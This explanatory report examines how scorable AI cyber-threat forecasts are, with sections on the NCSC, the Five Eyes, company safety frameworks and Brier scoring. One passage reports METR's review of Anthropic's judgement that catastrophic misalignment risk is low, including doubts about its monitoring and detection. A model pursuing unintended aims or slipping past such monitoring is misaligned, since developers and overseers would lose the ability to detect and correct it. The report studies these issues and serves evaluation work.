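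A scorer can try this check before the due date with a made-up outcome, such as attacks on large companies falling by a tenth while attacks on households double. If two people cannot agree whether "the volume of cyber attacks" has risen in that case, they are unlikely to agree about a real one. Asking more than two people may also help. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which people rated intelligence reports against the US analytic standards. Single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment took at least three.

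Careful wording reduces disputes but does not end them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, even though people there write them with resolution in mind.

### Seven sentences from the NCSC

The table applies the test to three sentences from the NCSC's January 2024 assessment and four from its May 2025 assessment. None passes as written. "Repairable" means a scorer could supply the missing elements without changing what the NCSC predicted.

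| Forecast | Verdict | Missing element |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Fails | A count, a baseline, and a way to separate AI from other causes |
| 2024: More advanced uses are "unlikely" before 2025 | Repairable | A list of the uses; a source |
| 2024: Easier access for novices will "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat over two years | Repairable | A threshold for "contribute"; a source |
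| 2025: Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | Repairable | Whether a laboratory test counts; a meaning for "advanced"; a single end date; a source |
| 2025: AI will "almost certainly" reduce the time from disclosure to exploitation | Fails | A data set, an average, a baseline, and a way to separate AI from other causes |
| 2025: "Assuming a lag" in mitigation, a "realistic possibility" that critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 | Fails | A test for the lag; a measure of vulnerability |
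| 2025: There will "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" | Fails | A measure of the divide; a size that counts |

The forecast about advanced uses is close to scorable. It has a yardstick word and a clear deadline, the end of 2024, and a single confirmed case would presumably be enough to resolve it. But it is hard to decide what counts as an advanced use. In the sentence before, the NCSC judged that "more sophisticated uses" would be restricted to attackers with good data, expertise and resources, which suggests that some attackers would manage them. The two sentences are hard to reconcile if "sophisticated" and "advanced" mean the same thing, and the NCSC did not explain any difference between them. A scorer could start a list of advanced uses with advanced malware generation, which the NCSC's table of effects mentions as an example.

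The forecast about automated attacks has the ambiguity over "development" described earlier. In its next sentence, the NCSC writes that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", so a scorer can take "fully automated" to mean that no human steps in. But that sentence has no probability word, so on its own it rules out automated attacks, while "unlikely" leaves them possible.

### Recurring faults

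The simplest reason a warning can't be scored is that it describes the present, though readers may take it for a forecast. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that all types of attacker were already using AI, and in 2025 it wrote that adding AI to the country's systems "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface". Both statements may be useful, but no later event will resolve either. A prediction that AI will "continue" to make intrusions more efficient is a mixed case, because it claims both that AI already does this and that it will keep doing so.

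Near-truisms are harder to spot because they look like forecasts. For example, the NCSC reasoned that there was only a remote chance of everyone having AI for cyber defence by 2027, so there would almost certainly be a digital divide between systems that keep pace and systems that do not. On the yardstick, a remote chance is at most about 5%, which leaves at least 95% for the divide. The forecast thus restates the premise that some organisations will lack the technology, as some always have. Other examples from 2025 are that insufficient cyber security will increase opportunities for attackers, and that the spread of AI tools will extend access to "an expanded range" of attackers. It is hard to see how these could turn out false, and PHIA's rule against truisms is meant to prevent such forecasts.

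"Contribute to" has a similar effect. If AI helped one novice steal one password that led to one ransomware attack, it contributed to the global ransomware threat. A scorer could count one confirmed case as enough, but "likely" then looks far too cautious for something that has to happen only once, anywhere in the world, in two years. "Likely" makes more sense if the NCSC meant a noticeable share of ransomware, but the scorer would have to choose that share because the forecast doesn't specify it.

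Comparatives such as "more", "faster" and "heightened" need a baseline. The choice of measure also matters. According to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the agency's incident team handled 430 incidents in the year covered by the 2024 annual review, up 16% from 371, and sent 542 tailored notifications to affected organisations, up 110% from 258. Either count could stand for the "volume" of attacks, and both depend partly on how much the team chose to do. "Impact" is more ambiguous, because it could mean money, hours of disruption or the number of people affected.

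The time from disclosure to exploitation seems easier to score because researchers can measure it in days, but the result depends on which weaknesses they count and how they average the times. The NCSC's 2025 assessment put the current figure at "days" but specified neither. Suppose attackers exploit five published weaknesses after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 30 days in one year, and another five after 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 days in the next. The mean falls from 9.2 days to 5.4, but the median rises from 5 days to 6 and the fastest attack slows from one day to two. A scorer would also have to decide how to treat weaknesses that attackers exploited before anyone disclosed them, and the many that nobody exploits. Even after settling these questions, the scorer could determine only whether the time fell, not whether AI reduced it.

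The two readings of "to 2027" differ by a year, but end dates also cause other problems. In both assessments the NCSC added "and beyond" to some dates, so a change that has not happened by the date may still fit the forecast if it comes later. Other sentences have no date, and readers supply one. The 2025 key judgement that AI would increase the frequency of cyber threats has no deadline, but Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* added "by 2027". That is a fair inference from the assessment's title, but a scorer who makes it should record it as an inference.

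Some sentences contain several hedges. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that there was "a realistic possibility that these factors may become less important", where the factors are the expertise, equipment, time and money that advanced attacks require. The probability is attached to the claim that something "may" happen, which rules out almost nothing. The UK government's guidance on the yardstick advises analysts against using "might" in this way, as in "if X were to occur then Y might happen".

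A hedge can also apply to only part of a sentence. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". Grammatically, "almost certainly" seems to cover the increase too, but POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, paraphrased the increase as something that "could" follow. If POST is right, the NCSC gave no probability for the increase, which is the part that matters most to the public.

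People who read only an agency's press notice may get a different forecast from the one in its assessment. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that "there is a risk" that developers will put the speed of release ahead of security. The accompanying notice, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, says they "will almost certainly" do so, which turns a statement without a probability into one of at least 95%. The notice's headline also leaves out the condition about a lag in mitigation.

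### Assumptions that void the forecast

The 2024 assessment assumes no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", so every judgement in it is a conditional forecast, to be scored only if that assumption holds. Conditions are legitimate, but ODNI asks American analysts to explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong. The NCSC did some of this. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for exploits of unknown weaknesses, and that the assumption needed regular review.

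However, the NCSC gave no way to tell whether a breakthrough had occurred. Its glossary defines transformative AI almost circularly, as an advanced system "with transformative impact on society", and gives the example of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that surpass humans at most intellectual tasks. A strict reader would void the forecasts only after a breakthrough on that scale, but a looser reader might void them after any sudden improvement in AI models.

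The choice matters because a breakthrough is the most obvious way for the cautious forecasts to fail. Suppose a breakthrough has a 20% chance, and that advanced AI attacks appear in 80% of cases with a breakthrough and 5% of cases without one. The attacks then appear in 20% of cases overall, and four-fifths of those cases involve a breakthrough, which means the forecast no longer counts. A scorer who applies the assumption will therefore discard most of the misses and make the agency look more accurate than it was. This bias arises whenever the assumption rules out the main way the event could happen. One remedy is to publish scores both with and without the assumption.

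The condition in the 2025 forecast about critical systems has a different flaw. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that these systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, assuming "a lag, or no change" in defences. Some organisations always lag, so the condition is never clearly false. If attackers improve while defences stand still, systems become more vulnerable almost by definition, so a chance below 50% looks strangely low. Perhaps the NCSC meant a specific and serious degree of vulnerability. The NCSC also did not give the probability of a lag, which a reader would need to work out how worried to be.

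### The 2024 indicator

The 2024 assessment comes closest to giving resolution criteria in the rule quoted earlier, that increases in volume, complexity and impact "will indicate" effective use of AI by attackers. Naming an indicator is good practice, and PHIA's standards encourage it, but a short calculation shows that we could learn little from this one.

Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. Suppose that attacks rise in 90% of years without effective use of AI, and in 95% of years with it. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are using AI effectively, and then sees a rise, should raise that estimate only to 51%, because 95 ÷ (95 + 90) is about 0.51. Evidence that was twelve times as likely with AI as without it would raise it to 92%. The true figures are unknown, but attacks can rise for many other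 reasons. RUSI's account of the NCSC chief executive's 2026 speech, for instance, attributes 75% of attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, whose activity rises and falls with their foreign policy.

A fall in attacks would be more informative. On the same invented figures, it would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 33%. But the NCSC could explain a fall too, by pointing to defenders' use of AI.

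The indicator is also circular, because the same rise in the figures would count both as the effect the NCSC predicted and as the evidence for what caused it.

The same assessment could supply a better indicator. The NCSC rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers with each stage of an attack. It expected the least skilled group to gain "significant uplift" in social engineering, phishing and passwords, but "no uplift" in lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in). A new ransomware gang or a war would probably increase both kinds of activity. If novices became much better at phishing but no better at lateral movement, AI would be a more plausible cause than it is for a general rise. Unlike the original indicator, this prediction could fail, though someone would have to define "uplift", and other causes, such as a cheap phishing kit that uses no AI, could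 produce the same pattern.

### How many key judgements pass

Key judgements summarise an assessment at its start and are the part that most readers see. Counting the forecasts in them requires a rule. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) offers a model from a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts separated unconditional forecasts, conditional forecasts and explanations of events. The database included a repeated judgement only once.

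The count below adapts that approach. Each sentence in the key judgements counts once, even if it predicts two things, such as volume and impact. A sentence is a forecast if it makes a claim, conditional or not, about the period after publication. An end date counts only if the sentence states it and does not add "and beyond".

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the key judgements | 11 | 7 | 18 |
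| About the present only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecasts | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Forecasts with a yardstick word | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Forecasts with an end date | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Forecasts with a stated threshold or baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasts with a named source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasts that pass all six questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 14 passes. The result is the same if the scorer splits the compound sentences, drops the conditional forecast about a lag, or takes missing dates from the assessment's title, as Mandel and Barnes took theirs from the report's time frame.

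A more generous rule would let the scorer supply a threshold and a source, provided that the event and its cause stay as the NCSC described them. Two forecasts, or 14%, would then be usable, one about advanced uses before 2025 and one about ransomware. Another reader might admit one or two more. This count excludes the forecasts about automated attacks and exploitation times because the NCSC put them in the body of the 2025 assessment. They are more specific than anything in that year's key judgements, but a scorer who reads only the summary will miss them.

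The NCSC used a yardstick word for probability in 12 of the 14 forecasts, but it took far less care in defining the events. Defining them broadly may have made high probabilities easier to give, since seven of the 12 words are "almost certainly", and it is easier to be almost certain of a broad claim than of a narrow one. An analyst who had to name a count, a percentage rise and a date might well have chosen "likely" instead.

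A score of zero means that nobody can work out the NCSC's accuracy from these key judgements without first rewriting them. It does not imply that the forecasts were wrong or that readers were foolish to act on them.

### What vague wording is good for

Knowing only the direction of a change is enough for some decisions. A hospital manager who reads that attackers will exploit published weaknesses sooner knows to install security fixes sooner, whichever average the NCSC had in mind. But the manager cannot tell from the warning whether to aim for a week or an hour, or how much to spend.

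Vague wording can also protect sources. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, and a forecast that named a particular group, tool and month might show that group what the agency had seen. This is a good reason to leave out some details, but a less convincing reason to omit a baseline for incident numbers that the agency publishes every year.

Some forecasters gave Lehner and colleagues a further reason, that demands for clarity would severely limit their ability to express what they meant. One phrase at issue came from a prediction that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. The phrase conveys that a government will accept less than it wanted, which a list of treaty terms might not. But after a negotiated settlement, each side could claim that the other had backed down.

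Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a statement too vague to judge afterwards can hardly have been ideal information for a decision beforehand. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and describing an event vaguely is one way of avoiding them. An agency can, however, keep a precise forecast secret. The Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones. An agency could do the same with thresholds and sources, though outsiders would then have to rely on it to report its own misses.

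## How other governments, AI companies and security vendors word their forecasts

The NCSC used a yardstick word in 12 of the 14 forecasts in its 2024 and 2025 key judgements. In June 2026, the agency and its closest allies issued a joint forecast about AI with no yardstick word. Other issuers mostly state probabilities less clearly than the NCSC, although some give a number or make it clearer who will decide the outcome.

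### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, six senior officials from the Five Eyes cyber agencies, including the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, signed a short call to action. In their main forecast, they state that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence, and that the "timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

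"Anticipated" is on neither the British nor the American scale. "Likely" means almost the same thing on both, so the officials could have used that word with little risk of confusion.

The predicted event is harder to define than its probability. To check whether models exceeded industry expectations, a scorer would need a record of what the industry expected in June 2026, and the agencies cited none. The forecast could also make itself less likely to come true, because companies that believe it will expect more of the next models.

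"Months" could mean any time from August 2026 to just before June 2028, when the wait would reach two years. The officials repeated the contrast near the end, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". That sentence is about how often an organisation should revise its plans, so it doesn't help date the forecast.

Two news outlets and a law firm turned these sentences into three different predictions. CyberScoop reported that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available to the public within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, said models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" were only months away. Mishcon de Reya wrote that advanced models were "likely" to increase cyber risk, a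 probability word that the agencies had not used in their forecast.

By early December, scorers could already reach different verdicts depending on which version they used. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI had found that, with its safeguards switched off, the model could break into a well-defended simulated network. CyberScoop's version could be scored as true if an ability counts as publicly available even when safeguards block most attempts to use it. The same test is weak evidence for The Decoder's version, because taking over a small simulated network is far from taking down a government. To score the law firm's version, a scorer would first need a measure of risk.

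The statement is still useful as advice. The officials listed five practical steps, such as installing security fixes faster and replacing unsupported systems, and said none was new. A company should probably take those steps whether the change comes in three months or twenty. But it would need a clearer date to decide whether to replace an old control system this year or wait for the next planned shutdown.

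### Speeches by the head of the NCSC

The NCSC set itself a rule to use the yardstick for every prediction, but it is unclear whether the rule covers its chief executive's speeches. Only one of Horne's two main warnings of 2026 uses the yardstick.

In a lecture at RUSI on 17 June, he said that by 2028 attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* and The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) both use this wording. RUSI wrote "likely" in its summary and said the attacks would happen "at scale". Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) repeated RUSI's version in the body of the article, but its introduction said that hackers "will" do this.

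RUSI's version lowers the midpoint from 85% to 65%, but it also describes a narrower event. One attack on one water company might satisfy the "highly likely" version, whereas attacks "at scale" would require many. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, so both versions could be reasonable. A scorer should keep each probability with the event it was given for.

The reports also differ on the base rate. RUSI reported that the NCSC dealt with over 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure and its wider ecosystem in the twelve months to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states. Computer Weekly put the 200 incidents between January and May and, in its opening sentence, linked all of them to states. The shorter period raises the rate from about 17 incidents a month to 40. A forecaster who used the higher rate would expect 480 incidents a year, and might wrongly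 conclude that attacks had fallen by more than half if the next annual figure was 200.

In November Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". "Real prospect" has no official probability range. Martin, who reported the speech from an advance text, wrote that the rise would happen "in the coming months" but did not put those words in quotation marks, so the deadline may be Martin's paraphrase.

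Whether an "unprecedented rise" has occurred depends on whether the scorer measures the increase or the total. Constantin writes that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support. The agency had handled 430 incidents in the year covered by its 2024 review, up 59 from the year before. If the count rose from 337 back to 430, the increase of 93 would be larger than that earlier one, but the total would only match the 2024 figure, and a listener who heard "unprecedented" would probably expect something worse.

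The annual review that Horne was launching used the yardstick's terms in several places. In one passage that Constantin quotes, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states "will routinely use AI cyber" for geopolitical ends. The word "routinely" makes this forecast hard to score. The Five Eyes officials had written in June that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", so a scorer needs to know how much more use would count as routine. Martin and ABC News both left out "highly likely" when they reported the forecast, and wrote that the states "will" do it.

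Elsewhere in the review, the NCSC said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", but that this was "not a given" and would need investment and disciplined adoption. The forecast is right if defenders stay ahead, but if they fall behind, the agency can say that they didn't invest enough. A version that gave a probability and a level of investment could turn out to be wrong, though it would be harder to write.

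The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the press notice for the review, was stronger than the agency's forecast. It announced that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word and no mention of ransomware. Two years from publication is November 2028, whereas the forecast's "by 2028" could mean the start of that year. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's chapter on this subject, NCSC called AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations, which gives a probability but not the size of the increase.

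### Other government and international assessments

The main American forecast is the U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced the latest edition on 18 March. The new edition covers threats over the coming year and names AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies, according to *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026). Its one-year horizon makes it easier to score than the NCSC's two-year forecast, because fewer outside changes can interfere and a new edition comes out as the old one falls due.

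An annual series also shows what an agency has stopped discussing. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment covers AI in combat and economic competition but omits disinformation. If AI-made disinformation caused serious trouble that year, a scorer who looked only at published forecasts would record no error. The agency may have omitted the topic because it thought the threat was small, because it thought the topic belonged elsewhere, or for political reasons. Readers can't tell which, so scorers should not count the omission as a forecast of 0%.

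Europol, the European Union's police agency, often writes about what AI could do. In its four-yearly threat assessment, *The changing DNA of serious and organised crime* (2025), it wrote that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". Because the sentence uses "could" and has no date, it would not be wrong even if no such network ever appeared.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work. It often says that the evidence does not settle a question, such as whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Nobody can score "uncertain" as a prediction, and it does not give policymakers the odds they may need. But it is more informative than a confident sentence with an escape clause, because readers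 learn from it that experts have looked and found no clear answer.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies seldom forecast attacks as the NCSC does. Their safety frameworks, which are policies for handling dangerous abilities, instead set capability thresholds and specify the protections that apply once a model reaches one. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI said a model would reach the "Critical" cyber threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", it was not predicting that anyone would use the model for a major attack.

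The probability that a rating is correct can be very different from the probability of harm. In a hypothetical case, a company is 95% sure that a model has crossed a threshold. There is a 40% chance that someone will get round the model's safeguards within a year, a 30% chance that this person will then attempt a major attack, and a 10% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 1% chance of a successful attack by this route. An alarming rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that harm is likely, though even a 1% chance of a very large loss may justify expensive protection.

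Companies also apply protections before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had definitely reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. It added the safeguards because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible.

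It is sensible for a company to take precautions when it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, but the phrase gives readers little information about probability. If a company rules out an ability only when the chance of it is below 5%, then "cannot rule out" covers everything from 5% to 100%. Whether a company can rule out an ability also depends on how thoroughly it has tested the model. A developer that runs few tests can rule out very little, and may describe a harmless model in the same words that a more thorough developer uses for a dangerous one.

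Some companies forecast that a future model will cross a threshold. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following month it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level, but said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

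Whether OpenAI's forecast came true depends on which event it is taken to predict. OpenAI applied its "High" protections within weeks of the forecast, but its own evidence did not settle whether a model had the ability. A public document makes it easy to confirm that the protections were applied, but OpenAI had unusual control over that outcome because it made the forecast, built the model and decided on the rating. A test by an outside body such as AISI would be a more independent way to settle whether a model had the ability.

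Companies have commercial reasons to overstate the danger of their products as well as to understate it, so readers can't assume that they always play it down. A high rating can bring costly safeguards and restrictions on customers, but it also advertises a powerful product.

### What "low" risk means

A risk level is closer to a forecast of harm than a threshold is. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was "low" as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

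"Low" is on neither official scale, and people use it for different probabilities depending on the harm. A 3% chance of rain is low, but few people would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing. The period also matters, because a steady risk of 1% a year amounts to almost 10% over ten years.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested,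 partly because of examples left out of the public version.

In intelligence terms, METR accepted the probability but had little analytic confidence in the case for it. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out that low confidence, which is the more useful finding. If, as METR reasoned, the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much damage, a more capable model could make the July rating obsolete even if the safeguards stayed the same.

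A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the rating was right. That outcome has a 99% chance if the risk is 1% and a 90% chance if the risk is 10%, so it would favour the lower estimate only slightly. The grounds for the rating, which METR examined, therefore matter more than they would for a common event.

### Vendors and analyst firms

Security vendors and analyst firms publish some of the most precise-looking predictions. Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses, predicted in August 2024 that generative AI would be involved in 17% of cyber attacks and data leaks by 2027. In March 2025 it predicted that by 2027 AI agents would halve the time needed to exploit exposed accounts.

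The 17% is the predicted size of a share, not a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one. Gartner didn't say how likely the prediction was to prove right, or how close the true share had to be for it to count as right. If the true share were 14%, Gartner and a critic might disagree about whether the prediction had failed. A range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that the share falls between 10% and 25%, would have avoided that argument.

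The share would also be very hard to measure. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks, find clear signs of AI in 120, and cannot tell either way in another 300. The true share could be anywhere from 12% to 42%, and attacks that nobody notices would widen the range further. The prediction about exposed accounts has the same problem as the NCSC's forecast of faster exploitation. Nobody can check whether a time has halved without a starting figure and a rule for averaging.

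Yearly trend lists are usually worded more loosely. A vendor may say that attackers will use AI more, that phishing will become more convincing and that companies will struggle to keep up. Each prediction would probably have come true in almost any recent year. If ten such trends each have a 90% chance of continuing, a forecaster who predicts that all ten will continue should get about nine right.

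Vendors sometimes score their own past predictions. IBM, which sells security products and services, has reviewed the trends it predicted for 2024, and it deserves credit for reminding readers of them. But a company that scores its own predictions also chooses how to interpret them. If four of ten predictions clearly came true, two clearly failed and four are arguable, a generous scorer can report 80% and a strict one 40% without either saying anything false. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the score depends on interpretation.

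Gartner's *Predicts* reports have included a look back at earlier predictions, for which the firm deliberately picked one that was largely on target and one that missed. The firm was candid about failure, but it could have picked one of each whether it was right nine times in ten or one time in ten. Readers would need a full list of past predictions to know how often it was right.

A vendor's commercial interest is a reason to check its forecasts but not to dismiss them. A company that sells protection against AI-written phishing gains from alarm about it, but may also see more phishing than anyone else. Commercial interest probably affects which threats vendors write about as much as what they say about them, since few firms will publicise a danger their products don't reduce.

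### The issuers compared

The last column records whether the issuer has published anything that lets readers judge its earlier forecasts.

| Issuer and forecast | Probability stated | Scale named | Date | Measurable event | Record published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies: AI transforms attack and defence | None ("anticipated") | No | "months" | No | None with the statement |
| Horne, June 2026: AI used against old infrastructure technology | "Highly likely" | His agency's yardstick fits | By 2028 | Partly; one confirmed case might do | None with the speech |
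| Horne, November 2026: unprecedented rise in incidents | None ("real prospect") | No | "coming months", in the press report | Partly; several counts exist | None with the speech |
| Europol, 2025: AI-controlled criminal networks | None ("could") | No | None | No | None with the forecast |
| OpenAI, 2025: upcoming models reach "High" in biology | None ("expect") | Capability levels only | None | Yes, if the event is the company's own rating | Ratings of individual models |
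| Anthropic, July 2026: catastrophic risk from misalignment | "Low" | Neither official scale | As of July 2026 | Only if a catastrophe occurs | Outside review of the reasoning |
| Gartner, 2024: AI involved in 17% of attacks | None; 17% is a quantity | No | By 2027 | In principle, but many attacks stay hidden | Selected predictions |

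## Scoring a set of forecasts

Hardly any of the official forecasts quoted so far can be scored, so the arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented set. Suppose an agency published ten forecasts that pass all six questions, and all ten have reached their deadlines. It gave four events a 97% chance, and all four happened. It gave another four an 85% chance, and three happened. It gave the last two a 30% chance, and one happened. On the British yardstick, these would be four "almost certain", four "highly likely" and two "unlikely" judgements.

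### The Brier score

The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the forecast probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

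Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, oᵢ is its outcome (1 or 0), and Σ means the sum over all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and its scores are comparable with modern ones once halved.

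| Forecast | Events | Happened | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4 | 4 | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.0036 |
| 85% | 4 | 3 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.7900 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | 0.5800 |
| All | 10 | 8 | | | 1.3736 |

Dividing 1.3736 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.137. The one failed 85% forecast accounts for more than half of it.

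Because the penalty is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". An analyst who believes an event has an 80% chance expects a penalty of 0.160 if she writes 80%, and 0.170 if she exaggerates to 90%. If the scorer used plain differences instead of squares, she would expect 0.32 for writing 80% and only 0.20 for writing 100%, so she would do best by claiming certainty. Kolassa gives the same warning about plain differences in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Managers can undo the benefit of a proper score by offering a prize for first place or a bonus for passing a threshold. As MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*, these rewards tempt forecasters who are slightly behind to gamble on extreme probabilities.

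A score of 0.137 means little until the reader knows how hard the events were to predict. Eight of the ten happened, so the base rate within the set was 80%. A forecaster who said 80% every time would have scored 0.160, and the agency's score is about 14% better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agency, because nobody knew the 80% in advance. A forecaster who said 70% every time, based on past experience, would have scored 0.170.

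### The three parts of the score

The Brier score splits exactly into outcome variance, minus discrimination, plus calibration error:

B = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

Group k contains the Nₖ forecasts that share the probability fₖ, and oₖ is the proportion of their events that happened. The proportion of all the events that happened is ō. Meteorologists call the three parts uncertainty, resolution and reliability. "Resolution" here does not mean deciding whether an event happened.

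| Group | Proportion that happened | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.00 | 4 × (1.00 − 0.80)² = 0.160 | 4 × (0.97 − 1.00)² = 0.0036 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 4 × (0.75 − 0.80)² = 0.010 | 4 × (0.85 − 0.75)² = 0.0400 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 2 × (0.50 − 0.80)² = 0.180 | 2 × (0.30 − 0.50)² = 0.0800 |
| Sum divided by 10 | | 0.035 | 0.012 |

The outcome variance is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.160, and 0.160 − 0.035 + 0.012 gives 0.137 again.

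*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation, which can be checked on the 85% group. The average penalty in that group is 0.1975, the sum of two parts. The first, 0.01, is the squared gap between the forecast of 85% and the 75% of events that happened. The second, 0.1875, is 0.75 × 0.25, the variance left among the four outcomes. The same split works in every group because oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² always equals (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaged over the ten forecasts, the variance left inside the groups is 0.125, which is the total variance of 0.160 minus the 0.035 that the agency accounted for by sorting the events into groups.

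The agency cannot influence the outcome variance. It peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do. It also equals the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, therefore calls a set of forecasts useful only if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error, as it does here.

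Discrimination of 0.035 means that the agency's sorting accounted for about 22% of the variance. Raising that figure would require better evidence or better analysis. Calibration error is easier to fix, because the agency can keep its analysis and change only its probabilities. With perfect calibration it would have scored 0.125. Because the errors are squared, the agency has to look at the individual groups to see their direction. Its 85% forecasts were too high and its 30% forecasts were too low. Both errors are overconfident, since they put the probability too far from 50%. An agency with the opposite fault can apply a formula that moves its probabilities away from 50%. Brier described a forecaster with this kind of problem, whose 85 rain forecasts were somewhat related to how often it rained but who still needed to adjust the scale.

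Ten forecasts are too few to show whether the agency has good calibration or discrimination, so it should not change anything yet. A perfectly calibrated agency that made the same ten forecasts would, on average, show a calibration error of 0.037 by chance alone, three times the figure here. Siegert gives corrections for this bias, which also affects the estimate of discrimination. Applied to the invented set, the corrections make both estimates negative, although the true values cannot be.

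### Scoring a range

If the agency wrote "highly likely" instead of 85%, the scorer normally uses the midpoint of the term's range, 80–90%. Scoring the forecast again at 80% and at 90% shows how much that choice affects the score.

| Probability used | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

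If the event happens, the forecast scores 0.01 when read as 90% and 0.04 when read as 80%, where lower is better. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64. The agency should not be allowed to choose which probability to score after the outcome is known, because it could pick the one with the better score.

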